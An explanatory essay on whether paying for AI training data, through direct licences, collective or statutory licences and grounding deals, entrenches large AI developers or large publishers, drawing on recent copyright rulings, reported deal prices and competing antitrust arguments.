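# Does paying for AI training data entrench large companies?

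## What is paid for, and on what terms

Companies and research groups that develop AI models train them on books, news articles, photographs, songs and computer code made by other people. Copyright protects much of this material. Developers at first copied it without permission or payment, and many still do. Authors, newspapers and record labels have sued. Information is Beautiful, in *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026), counted over 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them about copyright. Meanwhile, some developers have begun to sign licences, and courts and governments have started to work out whether the rest must pay, and how.

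Payment affects competition as well as authors' incomes. A fee that the largest developers would hardly notice could keep a new company out of the market, and the money could go to a few big publishers and record labels. How likely either outcome is depends a good deal on what the developer buys and on what terms.

### Training and grounding

A training input is any work or data that a developer copies to train a model. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the developer first gathers huge amounts of text by downloading web pages, scanning books or using ready-made collections. It then cleans the text and cuts it into short fragments. The model predicts each fragment from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions more accurate. After training, the model generates answers without consulting the originals,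 although it can sometimes reproduce passages it has memorised.

Grounding happens later, when someone asks a question. The system runs a search, fetches a few pages, adds their text to the question and generates an answer from both. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a model that finished training in the spring answer a question about last night's election.

Training draws mostly on archives, while grounding repeatedly draws on new or specific material and may produce an answer that saves the reader a visit to the publisher's site. A developer that must pay for training inputs does so before it has a product or customers, but it can pay for grounding out of the revenue from users' questions. A training fee is therefore more likely than a grounding fee to be a barrier to entry, a cost to new firms that keeps some of them out of a market. This holds only if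 publishers do not also demand a large upfront payment for grounding.

### Forms of payment

A direct licence is a contract between one developer and one rightsholder, whoever owns a work's copyright or controls its licensing. The rightsholder is often a publisher rather than the author. In 2024 News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a direct licence with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) puts the deal at $250 million over five years. Either side can refuse a deal, and the public rarely learns more about the terms than a headline figure.

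Negotiating with thousands of rightsholders one at a time would be slow and expensive, so in music a collecting society usually licenses many rightsholders' works together and divides the money among them. GEMA does this in Germany for composers, lyricists and music publishers. A bar in Munich that pays GEMA a tariff may play recordings of anything in GEMA's repertoire. Lawyers call such a contract a blanket licence.

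Under a statutory licence, also called a compulsory licence, the law grants permission at a set rate and the rightsholder cannot refuse. In the United States, once a song has come out on record, any other artist may record a version of it by paying the rate that a panel of copyright judges sets. A levy is a charge fixed by law on a product, service or revenue, rather than on the use of a particular work, and it goes into a fund for rightsholders. Germany has charged makers and importers of recording equipment in this way since 1965, on the reasoning that people will copy music at home even if the law forbids it.

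Revenue sharing ties the payment to what the platform earns. YouTube gives video makers a share of the advertising income from their videos, and the start-up ProRata has promised publishers something similar for AI answers. Rob Kelly, a podcast host who keeps a running list of AI deals, told The Media Copilot in September 2026 that as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money.

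A news bargaining law presses platforms to make payment deals with news publishers but doesn't set the price. Under Australia's 2021 code, the government can designate a platform, which must then negotiate with publishers. If talks fail, an arbitrator chooses between the two sides' final offers, and the platform must accept the result.

For a new developer, these arrangements differ most in how many negotiations they require and whether rightsholders can refuse. Direct licences require a separate negotiation for each catalogue, and a rightsholder can refuse or sell exclusively to a rival. A blanket licence replaces many negotiations with one. Under a statutory licence, rightsholders cannot refuse. Almost any of these payments can be either a flat fee, which is the same whatever the payer earns, or a revenue-based fee, which is a share of what the payer earns. A start-up may not have ten million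 dollars to pay a flat fee. A fee of two percent of revenue would never exceed what it takes in, but could still be more than it can spare. AI developers have so far relied mainly on direct licences. Several reform proposals would extend statutory licences or levies to training.

### What the law requires

Copyright law determines whether a developer has to pay for training data. In the United States, that depends on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission or payment. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) sets out the four factors that judges weigh in each case: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours a "transformative" use, one that puts the work to a new purpose. Ohio State University Libraries compared the early AI rulings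 and found that purpose and market effect had mattered most.

Two of those rulings came within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup found that training on their books was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so". But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library, and Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains that the judge did not excuse this.

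The piracy finding exposed Anthropic to enormous damages, and it settled for $1.5 billion. A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. ABC News's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large. The $3,000 is better understood as compensation for taking a book from a pirate site than as a price for training on it, although people often cite it as a training price. It is four times the $750 minimum that US law normally sets for infringing a registered work. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that had bought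 the same books lawfully would have owed their authors nothing more for the training.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models, and Meta won. PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases, records in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) that Judge Vince Chhabria also found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and that they offered no evidence of it. Chhabria was still far less friendly to developers than the result suggests. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering on the other side. The harm Chhabria had in mind was dilution, in which large numbers of machine-written books compete with human ones without copying any of them.

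Rightsholders also cite existing licensing deals to argue that unpaid training harms a market. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, told a New York court that robust licensing markets for training now exist and that unpaid training harms them. Judges Alsup and Chhabria had both declined to count lost training fees as harm. Chhabria thought the argument circular, since authors lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one. If a higher court disagrees, rightsholders can use every licence that a rich developer signs as evidence against developers who have not paid.

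The first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, as Law360 noted in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Three computer science students from Toronto had founded the developer, ROSS Intelligence, to build a legal search tool. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, drawing on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held for the court that this was not fair use, because ROSS aimed to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The decision may not apply widely, because ROSS's tool generated no new text and only returned passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. A general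 chatbot is also a less obvious substitute for any one of its training inputs.

The highest-stakes case is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein has a dozen or so suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September 2026, both sides asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. By 11 November, he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders and had not ruled, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers assert 10.8 million works. At the Bartz rate, that would come to about $32 billion. A court need not use that rate, and far fewer works may qualify, but the possibility of such a large payment helps explain why a defendant might prefer to sign licences.

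In one of the briefs, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, as Rijo reports. Other suits are still open too. In one over song lyrics, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing on 30 October, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. US courts had not settled the fair use question when Williams (2026) reviewed the rulings in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in early November.

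European Union law has a written copyright exception for text and data mining, which the 2019 copyright directive defines as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Stober and Dornis describe two versions of the exception. Research organisations and heritage institutions may mine anything to which they have lawful access, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Everyone else, including companies, may do so unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice on its website. A blogger who has never heard of this rule therefore gives permission by default. A publisher that opts out can still sell permission to mine its work, though there is no agreed technical standard for the opt-out notice.

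Whether training a chatbot counts as text and data mining is in dispute. Stober and Dornis argue that it does not, because mining extracts knowledge from works while a generative model produces new material that resembles them. The EU's highest court could decide the question in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. In November 2026 its adviser, whose opinion does not bind the court, provisionally took the opposite view. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats training as copying and says the text and data mining exception can apply to it without conflicting with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably prejudicing rightsholders. Szpunar advised the court to leave that question aside, since nothing indicated that Google had trained on this publisher's articles. He was stricter about grounding. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains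 that an answer that lets the reader skip the article, or a system that scrapes past a paywall, can infringe press publishers' rights, although anyone remains free to use the facts.

The exception does not protect every developer in Europe either. On 31 July 2026 a German court ruled that Suno, whose software generates songs, had violated copyrights and must disclose the revenue it made from doing so (Claims Journal, *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules*, 2026). GEMA brought the case (Green, *Humans 1, AI 0*, 2026). Japan has a permissive exception for copying that is not for the enjoyment of the work's expression, though its scope is unclear. The United Kingdom's exception is narrow and covers only non-commercial research.

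### The deals so far

Kelly's list of known content deals had reached 99 entries by September 2026. It starts with a deal between *The New York Times* and Google and ends with one between OpenAI and Yelp, the business review site. The real total is presumably higher, and the missing deals are more likely to be small than large. The Copyright Alliance's list, *AI Licensing* (2025), also includes collective licences.

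Most of the developers in the best-known deals are large companies. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists recent agreements between Google and the publishers Reach and CNN, between Microsoft and Australia's Nine Entertainment, and between OpenAI and India's two largest newspaper groups. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno, a much smaller company, now trains on licensed music after settling with Warner Music Group, one of the three major record companies. Prices are public for only some of these deals.

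| Rightsholder | AI developer | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years | The Media Copilot |
| News Corp | Meta | up to $50 million a year | Tobitt |
| The New York Times | Google | $100 million | The Media Copilot |
| Bennett, Coleman (*The Times of India*) | OpenAI | perhaps $5 million a year | Tobitt |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | perhaps $3 million a year | Tobitt |

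These figures are not market prices for training inputs, because the contracts cover different bundles of rights and some of the money goes toward ending lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha*, like Warner, signed with a developer that it had been suing. The Indian figures are a trade publication's estimates. Still, the payments vary widely, with News Corp getting about ten times as much a year from OpenAI as the publisher of *The Times of India* may get. The figures also leave out costs, which matter for judging who gains. Kelly argues that licensing income is nearly pure profit, so $50 million a year, though modest beside a media company's revenue, could exceed the annual profit of most of News Corp's publications.

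The deals have also shifted from training toward grounding. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training. In 2026 training is the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent, and grounding is catching up. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because a contract can include training without making it the emphasis, and Kelly does not think training deals are finished. Still, the shift fits the legal position, since a developer that hopes to train for free under fair use or the European exception has less hope of grounding for free. Publishers also have fresh articles to offer every day. Some newer contracts go beyond content fees. Yelp's, for example, puts a request-a-quote button inside the AI answer, so a question about plumbers can bring Yelp a customer.

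### Two kinds of concentration

Paying for training data could entrench large companies in two ways, and either could happen without the other. Fees could leave fewer developers able to train models, and a few large rightsholders could collect most of the money and gain ground on smaller publishers and on authors. In a September 2026 filing, the Justice Department raised both concerns together, warning of an oligopoly in training and of "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies", as quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

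Suppose every developer must buy a blanket licence for a flat $50 million a year, and the collecting society divides the money equally among 500,000 authors. A developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.25% of its revenue, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue cannot afford the fee and closes. This leaves fewer developers but gives no rightsholder an advantage over another, because each author receives the same $100 a year from every remaining developer.

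If the terms were instead one percent of revenue, and the society paid all the money to the three largest publishers, the start-up would owe $50,000 and survive, while the large developer would owe $200 million. Competition among developers would be much as it was before, but the payments would favor the three largest companies in publishing.

The examples are artificial, but they show why evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. A fee's effect on developers depends on its size relative to their revenue and other costs, and on whether everyone can get a licence. Its effect on rightsholders depends on who holds the contracts and how the money moves from publisher to author.

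Sometimes the company that owns the data also trains on it. Thomson Reuters owns the Westlaw headnotes and has used them to train its own AI search function. It needs no licence to do this, and it used its copyright in the headnotes to stop ROSS, a competing start-up.

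## The case that payment protects large AI developers

On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the Manhattan court hearing the OpenAI cases. The department argued that if developers needed licences to train on copyrighted text, "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary" to pay for them. Those companies would then form an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. The department urged the court to prevent this by ruling that training is fair use.

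The government gave no estimate of the fees in its filing, so we can't tell how large a company would have to be to afford them. In a footnote, it declined to say whether developers could afford a licensing system or whether one could work in practice. That is hard to reconcile with its main argument, because the claim that only the largest companies could pay is itself a claim about financial feasibility. The footnote does make a weaker claim, that licensing would slow innovation and put American developers at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that often ignore US copyright. The ruling the government wants would also help OpenAI, which is a large company.

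The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, expects that requiring developers to license training data would limit training to companies that already own a large stock of data or can afford a deal with one that does. Developers train general-purpose models on billions or even trillions of works, many from the open web, and the EFF sees no feasible way to identify all the owners, let alone sign contracts with them. It argues that even if there were a way, most would-be competitors could not afford the prices that developers now pay.

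No company could find and negotiate with every blogger, so a strict duty to get permission would obstruct Google as well as a start-up. A duty to pay would favour Google, which can more easily afford the price. A collective or statutory licence could remove the need to negotiate with each owner, but it would make payment easier for start-ups only if the rate were low enough.

In 2024, the start-up investor Hunter Walk wrote in *Every time OpenAI cuts a check for training data* that he was happy to bet on small teams with new technical approaches, but not if they needed "nine figures worth of licensing deals" before they could experiment. He proposed a temporary safe harbour from copyright suits for developers that met certain transparency standards. Start-ups and researchers would not have to meet the standards until they released a model or passed a threshold such as 100,000 queries a day.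 Walk later added someone else's point that an oligopoly of AI developers would leave publishers with fewer bidders for their content.

Payment protects the largest developers in this way only if the law requires it and the fees are large compared with what a new developer can raise. The new developer must also have no good substitute for the licensed material, and rightsholders must be willing to enforce the rule against small companies. There is some evidence that substitutes are inadequate, since Common Corpus, a free collection of works that are out of copyright or openly licensed, does not work well in every domain. The other conditions are harder to establish, and competition scholars mostly dispute whether the law requires payment and whether rightsholders would enforce it against small companies.

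### Raising rivals' costs

A company will sometimes accept a new cost, or even cause one, because it hurts competitors more. Economists have long recognised this strategy, which they call raising rivals' costs. Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop set out the idea for antitrust lawyers in a 1986 article in the *Yale Law Journal*.

An incumbent, meaning a company already established in the market, gains from such a cost only if the harm to its competitors benefits it by more than it pays. If the cost keeps a competitor out, the incumbent keeps customers it would otherwise have lost. If competitors stay but have to charge more, the incumbent can raise its own price, and it gains if that price rises by more than its average cost does and not too many customers leave. A flat fee works mainly by keeping competitors out, because it does not grow with each extra customer and so gives a company that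 has already paid it little reason to charge that customer more.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $12 billion over five years if it has the market to itself, and $10 billion if a start-up enters. A duty to license training data would cost each of them $500 million. The start-up expects to make only $300 million before fees, so it stays out. The incumbent makes $11.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion more than if training had been free and the start-up had entered. But if the start-up has patient investors and enters anyway, the incumbent makes $9.5 billion, which is $500 million less than it would have made without the fee. On average, the incumbent gains from the duty only if the fee raises the chance that the start-up stays out by more than 25 percentage points, because a quarter of the $2 billion it would lose to competition is $500 million.

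This leaves out past copying. An incumbent that has trained on millions of works without permission could owe damages for them if the law turned against it, while a start-up that has not yet copied anything owes nothing. Suppose that by signing licences the incumbent raises its chance of losing a $30 billion judgment by five percentage points. The expected cost is $1.5 billion, which cancels the whole gain. In general, the incumbent comes out ahead only if

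p × G > F + q × L

where p is the amount by which the fee raises the chance that the rival stays out, G is the extra profit if it does, F is the incumbent's own fee, q is the added chance of losing in court, and L is the damages if it loses.

### Anticompetitive acquiescence

In *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, the American law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) apply this idea to AI licences. They first ask why large developers keep buying training licences, some of them from owners who have not sued them. Amazon's 2025 deal with *The New York Times* is one example. These developers say that training is fair use, and this defence is stronger if there is no market for training licences.

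Their explanation depends on how courts judge the effect of copying on the market for the original. Judges traditionally asked whether the copy took sales away. Increasingly they also count the licence fees the owner could have charged, if a market for such licences exists or is developing. No market for training licences existed when the first suits arrived in 2022, but every deal since then is evidence of one, and makes a court more likely to find that unpaid training costs owners money and is therefore unfair. After such a ruling, every developer has to pay, including those that never signed a deal. OpenAI and a few others will already be earning money from models they trained for free, while a new developer will have to pay from the start.

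Lemley and Noti-Victor call this anticompetitive acquiescence, in which a company concedes a legal question it could have won and benefits because its competitors suffer more. They recognise that incumbents may have to pay for past training too, but they expect rightsholders who are eager to settle to accept a lower price for it, and they think the incumbents are now big enough to pay. The head start would shrink over time, though, because developers replace their models often and the incumbents would need licences for the new ones too. The incumbents' lasting advantage would be that they can better afford licences.

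Lemley and Noti-Victor do not say that companies sign licences to hurt start-ups. In an article for the website ProMarket, they concede that anticompetitive intent is hard to show, since a company may simply want to end legal uncertainty. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the same companies are fighting dozens of other suits with much more money at stake. But many of the contracts also cover things that a fair use ruling on training would not provide, such as grounding, paywalled articles and live news feeds, so a developer that wants current news has a reason to sign that is unrelated to its competitors. The Department of Justice noted in its footnote that publishers can sell this kind of access whether or not training is free.

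Large developers also face a free-rider problem. If one developer's licences weaken fair use for everybody, the other large developers get the same protection from start-ups without paying for it, so each would rather another developer signed.

The legal part of the theory looks stronger than it did when the professors wrote. The appeals court in the ROSS case disagreed with Judges Alsup and Chhabria on whether lost training fees count as harm. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". According to Mills, the court noted that Thomson Reuters was already using the headnotes to train its own products, and concluded that a lack of licences to outsiders did not disprove the market. This supports the link between a licensing market and fair use, but it makes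 the AI developers' deals less important. If a court can infer a market partly from the owner's own AI product, rightsholders may not need OpenAI's contracts to prove a market exists.

### Google Books and music streaming

Lemley and Noti-Victor give two older examples from copyright. In one, Google had scanned copyrighted books to build a search tool, and authors and publishers sued. Google agreed to a settlement under which it would pay for the scanned books and share future revenue through a new registry. In return, it would be allowed to sell e-books and show readers up to 20 percent of each book for free. Opponents argued that this would give Google dominance in book search and, in practice, exclusive access to out-of-print books. A judge rejected the settlement in 2011, and Google won the case on fair use in 2015. If the judge had approved the settlement, there would have been no such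 precedent, and anyone starting a competing book search engine would probably have had to pay.

The Google Books example involves a settlement that nearly took effect but failed. The appeals court then ruled for Google even though the settlement had suggested that licensing was feasible, so evidence of a licensing market does not always defeat fair use. Lemley and Noti-Victor admit that the more competitive market they associate with the ruling did not fully arrive, in part because Google remained dominant in search. Lemley had represented Google in the case and publicly argued for the settlement at the time.

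In music streaming, the incumbents agreed to pay a royalty they may not have owed. The owner of a composition has separate rights over public performance and reproduction. Streaming a song is clearly a performance, but it was much less clear whether the temporary copies on servers and phones were reproductions that required a second royalty. Some services reportedly began paying it as early as 2001. In rate proceedings in 2008, the services accepted that they owed it, although the copyright judges noted that the law was unsettled. Spotify disputed the royalty in 2017, angered much of the industry and soon dropped the argument. Congress then wrote the second royalty into the Music Modernization Act.

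The professors think it is probably not a coincidence that few new streaming services have succeeded in the past decade. They are less sure that the second royalty made streaming more expensive overall, because the copyright judges have sometimes set a rate that takes both payments into account. The second royalty did add paperwork and legal risk, which burden small companies more. In return, the services got benefits that include protection from lawsuits over songs whose owners they cannot find. So this is a better example of a voluntary payment becoming law than of that payment keeping competitors out.

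Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to examine how settlements affect outsiders, and to give existing licences little weight when a use is highly transformative. The second proposal would help AI developers that are now in court. Lemley discloses that he represents two of them, Anthropic and Stability AI, and has represented Meta. Noti-Victor reports no conflicts. The two also accuse large developers of entrenching themselves, so their theory doesn't simply favour Lemley's clients.

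### Would anyone sue a start-up?

Shishene Jing published a reply to Lemley and Noti-Victor in July 2026. She investigated the AI industry at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, and has since done private work on AI markets. She argues that Lemley and Noti-Victor overlook enforcement. A precedent against unlicensed training, she says, costs a start-up nothing until someone sues it, wins and collects the money, and she thinks rightsholders have little reason to sue.

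A suit over training data is expensive whoever the defendant is. Lawyers have to examine the training data and the model, hire experts on how much the model has memorised, and often litigate for years. Questioning engineers and hiring a machine-learning expert costs the plaintiff about the same whether the defendant is a $100 billion company or a start-up with four employees, but the plaintiff can collect far less from the start-up. Small AI companies often have no revenue, spend their investors' money on computing and carry no insurance against copyright claims. If they lose, they go bankrupt and the plaintiff goes unpaid.

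Jing thinks publicity also gives copyright holders a reason to sue large AI companies rather than small ones. A newspaper can present itself as the victim when it sues OpenAI, but it looks like a bully if it sues a few engineers, and large papers have faced a backlash for suing bloggers. She finds the same pattern in Information is Beautiful's chart of AI copyright suits, where almost all the defendants are rich companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google, or well-funded ones such as Midjourney and Suno.

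Jing also compares copyright with other areas of law. Companies that buy patents only to sue over them prefer targets with cash. In one body of research, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash holdings roughly doubled its odds of being sued. Lawyers who bring group claims over unpaid wages go after national chains, and those who bring shareholder suits go after companies with high market values. Jing takes one exception seriously. Some patent owners send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical letters to small businesses and settle for a few thousand dollars each, which is profitable because each additional letter costs almost nothing. Copyright suits over training don't work this way yet, but small developers could become worthwhile targets if rightsholders form collective licensing bodies that can pursue standard claims in bulk.

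A collecting society can spare a start-up thousands of negotiations, but it can also make it worthwhile to pursue a start-up that no single publisher would have bothered to sue. Whether the start-up is better off depends on the fees the society charges.

Jing does not think small developers compete on equal terms. She is more worried about exclusive licences, which shut competitors out of a collection of data whatever courts decide about fair use.

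### The suit that closed ROSS

The start-up ROSS Intelligence tried to buy a licence for the Westlaw headnotes, but Westlaw refused because ROSS was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. ROSS used memos from a contractor instead, and Thomson Reuters sued it in 2020. That December, before any court had decided whether ROSS had done anything wrong, the company announced that it would close and said that the suit had made it harder to raise money.

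The case continued for years after ROSS stopped operating. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide it without a trial. In 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. ROSS appealed and pointed the judges to the Justice Department's filing in the OpenAI litigation. Thomson Reuters replied that the filing did not support a fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The appeal failed in September 2026.

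Jing's account does not easily explain why Thomson Reuters spent six years suing ROSS, which had little money for most of that time. Jing counts only the damages a plaintiff can collect, but a rightsholder that competes with a start-up also gains when the start-up closes. ROSS had advertised its prices against Westlaw's, and Montgomery-Reeves notes in the appeals court's opinion that some law firms had switched. Keeping such customers could justify the suit for Thomson Reuters even if it cost more than the damages would recover.

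The case is also weak evidence for the Justice Department's argument and for Lemley and Noti-Victor's. Westlaw would not sell ROSS a licence, so the price of licences was not why ROSS closed. No large AI developer set the precedent by agreeing to pay either. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, two years before the first suits over generative AI and well before OpenAI's big publishing deals. ROSS's closure shows the danger of letting owners refuse to license. ROSS could have used the headnotes at a set price under a statutory licence, or for nothing if training had been free.

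It is unclear how many other start-ups are in a similar position. Most publishers don't sell a product that a small AI company could replace, though publishers of legal, medical and financial information often do. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, even though ROSS's tool was not generative.

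A rightsholder can also put pressure on a smaller company without suing first. A demand letter costs much less than the kind of suit that Jing describes, and it can force the recipient to spend money on lawyers. In early 2025 News Corp sent a legal demand to Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine far smaller than Google's, over its copying of news articles. That March, Brave asked a court to rule that the copying was lawful. The dispute concerns search and grounding more than training, however, and Brave is larger than a four-person start-up.

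### Investors and legal risk

ROSS's account of its closure suggests that legal risk can harm a start-up through its investors, long before any judgment. Jing gives two answers to this objection. The first is that investors should not be very frightened if they understand that rightsholders rarely sue poor companies. The second is that any precedent on the licensing market will come from suits against large developers, because those are the suits that plaintiffs pursue to a judgment.

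The second answer does not resolve the objection. A ruling against OpenAI would also clarify the law for start-ups, and investors would take note of it. The first answer works only for a company that stays small. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail. They make their money on the few that become very large, and those companies are worth suing. Anthropic was a new company in 2021, when it began downloading pirated books, and it paid $1.5 billion for those downloads only after it had become a leading developer. An investor who backs a developer today has to allow for a similar bill if the company succeeds.

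How much this reduces investment is unclear, and neither side of the ProMarket exchange gives figures for start-ups that failed to raise money because of copyright. Investors can also back a company that builds its product on another developer's model, which leaves most of the legal risk of training with that developer. If copyright risk pushes investors toward such companies, there may be just as many AI start-ups as before, but fewer will train their own models.

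## The case that free use protects them

Supporters of paid licensing also worry that a few companies will dominate AI, but they blame free copying. The copyright blog Copyhype (2025) made this argument in a reply to Michael Carrier and Derek Slater, who had argued for limiting copyright to keep AI competitive. The blog points out that AI developers pay engineers, chip makers and power companies, and that nobody treats those payments as a threat to competition.

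Comparing licence fees with the cost of chips gives this argument less support than it seems to. Expensive chips keep small companies out of AI, but a licence fee would add to that expense. Anyone who thinks free copying protects large developers has to explain how a small developer could be worse off paying nothing than paying a fee.

### Data that nobody can sell

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gave one explanation in a draft of his article *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). Without property rights, he wrote in a passage that Copyhype quotes, nobody can price the information that AI developers use. Independent data producers then struggle to raise money, and production moves to large companies that can fund it from another business. Those companies are hard to imitate, so Barnett expected weak rights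 to bring "higher entry costs and increased concentration" in content and data production.

Suppose a collection of expert answers to medical questions costs $2 million to produce. It would be worth $300,000 to each of ten small developers and $5 million to one large developer. If the producer can prevent copying, it can charge each small developer $250,000 and cover its costs from them alone. If anyone can copy the collection once it is on sale, each small developer will wait for somebody else to buy it, and no independent company will produce it. The large developer can still commission the answers for itself and keep them secret, which leaves it $3 million ahead and with data that its competitors can't get.

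Copyhype gives Anthropic as an example. The company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to build a collection of scanned books. By its own account it spent "tens of millions of dollars" on the work, and it kept the collection secret. Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic needed no licence to train on books it had bought, but few start-ups could have afforded the scanning. A licence could let a data company scan the books once and sell the files to every small developer. A ruling that training is fair use would not by itself allow this, because selling copies is a different use.

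But a company can sell data without relying on copyright if it never publishes the data and its contract forbids the buyer to pass it on. The producer of the medical answers would probably do this. Barnett's argument applies better to news, novels and songs, which anyone can copy once they are released. Their publishers still earn money from readers and listeners, so free training would push this work into larger companies only if AI products took away much of that income.

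Barnett's passage is also about concentration among producers of content and data, not AI developers. Copyhype added the broader claims that licensing creates no new barriers and that companies will compete to build better datasets once works become "tradeable, marketable inputs". In the article as published in March 2026, the part on intellectual property omits the passage and argues that expensive original work will become harder to finance.

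Barnett sees little danger of monopoly among AI developers. He notes that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is not exclusive on either side and gave OpenAI the money and computing power it needed to enter the market. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 model partly from models that Meta and Alibaba had released openly. For weak copyright to entrench the largest AI developers in the way Barnett's draft describes, they must also own or finance the data.

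### What large developers already own

Several large companies own a lot of data. In *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026), Courtney Radsch sorts the data used in AI into four categories and describes how large companies gain from each. Radsch directs the journalism centre of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopoly.

| Category | Examples | Advantage of large developers |
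|---|---|---|
| The company's own data | Search queries, social media posts, usage logs | Competitors often have no access to it |
| Licensed data | Publishers' archives, data brokers' collections | They can pay more and offer publishers other benefits |
| Material on the public web | News sites, forums, government records | They can survive lawsuits over copying |
| Synthetic data, which AI models generate | Model outputs reused for training | Good outputs require a good model, trained on the other three |

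Radsch calls these categories layers because each makes the others more valuable. A company with a popular product uses data from its users to improve its models, and the better product attracts more users, who supply more data. The company can add licensed archives and web pages to this data. If a court makes the public web free to copy, a start-up and a company like Google both gain that layer, but the larger company can combine it with its own data.

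Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that everyone can use public information, but each user gains from it in proportion to their ability to exploit it. They think this ability probably depends on capital, so a developer with more computing power and more customers gets more out of the same free web page.

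Charging for the page would not necessarily help the smaller developer. Suppose free data is worth $1 billion to a large developer and $100 million to a small one, a ratio of ten to one. If each pays a flat fee of $50 million, the large developer keeps $950 million and the small one keeps $50 million, so the ratio rises to nineteen to one. If each pays a tenth of what it gains, the ratio stays at ten to one. The ratio falls only if the large developer pays a larger share of its gain than the small one does, or if the small one can buy something it could not have copied for free.

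The size of the incumbents' data advantage is also disputed. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, call fears about control of data "unjustified and overstated". As Radsch summarises this position, much proprietary data has substitutes, so owning it need not lead to dominance. If that is right, small developers need licences less, and free copying of the web protects the incumbents less.

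Radsch also thinks the present situation favours large companies because the law is unclear. Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers who face copyright claims over their AI products. A small developer cannot credibly promise the same, so a cautious customer may prefer Microsoft. Licences can remove this risk, but a final ruling that training is fair use would also remove much of it, at no cost to the small developer. Radsch's point is therefore a stronger objection to the long wait for a ruling than to free use.

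### Can small developers buy what they need?

Licensing could help small developers by letting them buy good data from specialists. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* cites streaming as a precedent. Streaming raised many legal questions at first, and in the group's account, copyright owners and platforms settled them together because courts had upheld the owners' rights. But streaming is a doubtful example for competition, since Lemley and Noti-Victor cite it as an industry that few new companies have managed to enter.

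Some specialists already exist. Barnett lists Bria, which offers licensed image collections, and Created by Humans, which is building a marketplace for authors' rights with the Authors Guild. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses publications collectively, announced a licence for AI training in March 2025. The economist Michael Smith said at a webinar sponsored by the Copyright Alliance that the number of licence agreements had grown from a handful in early 2023 to hundreds in 2026 (National Press Foundation, *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI*, 2026). This growth shows that licences are available, but not who can afford them.

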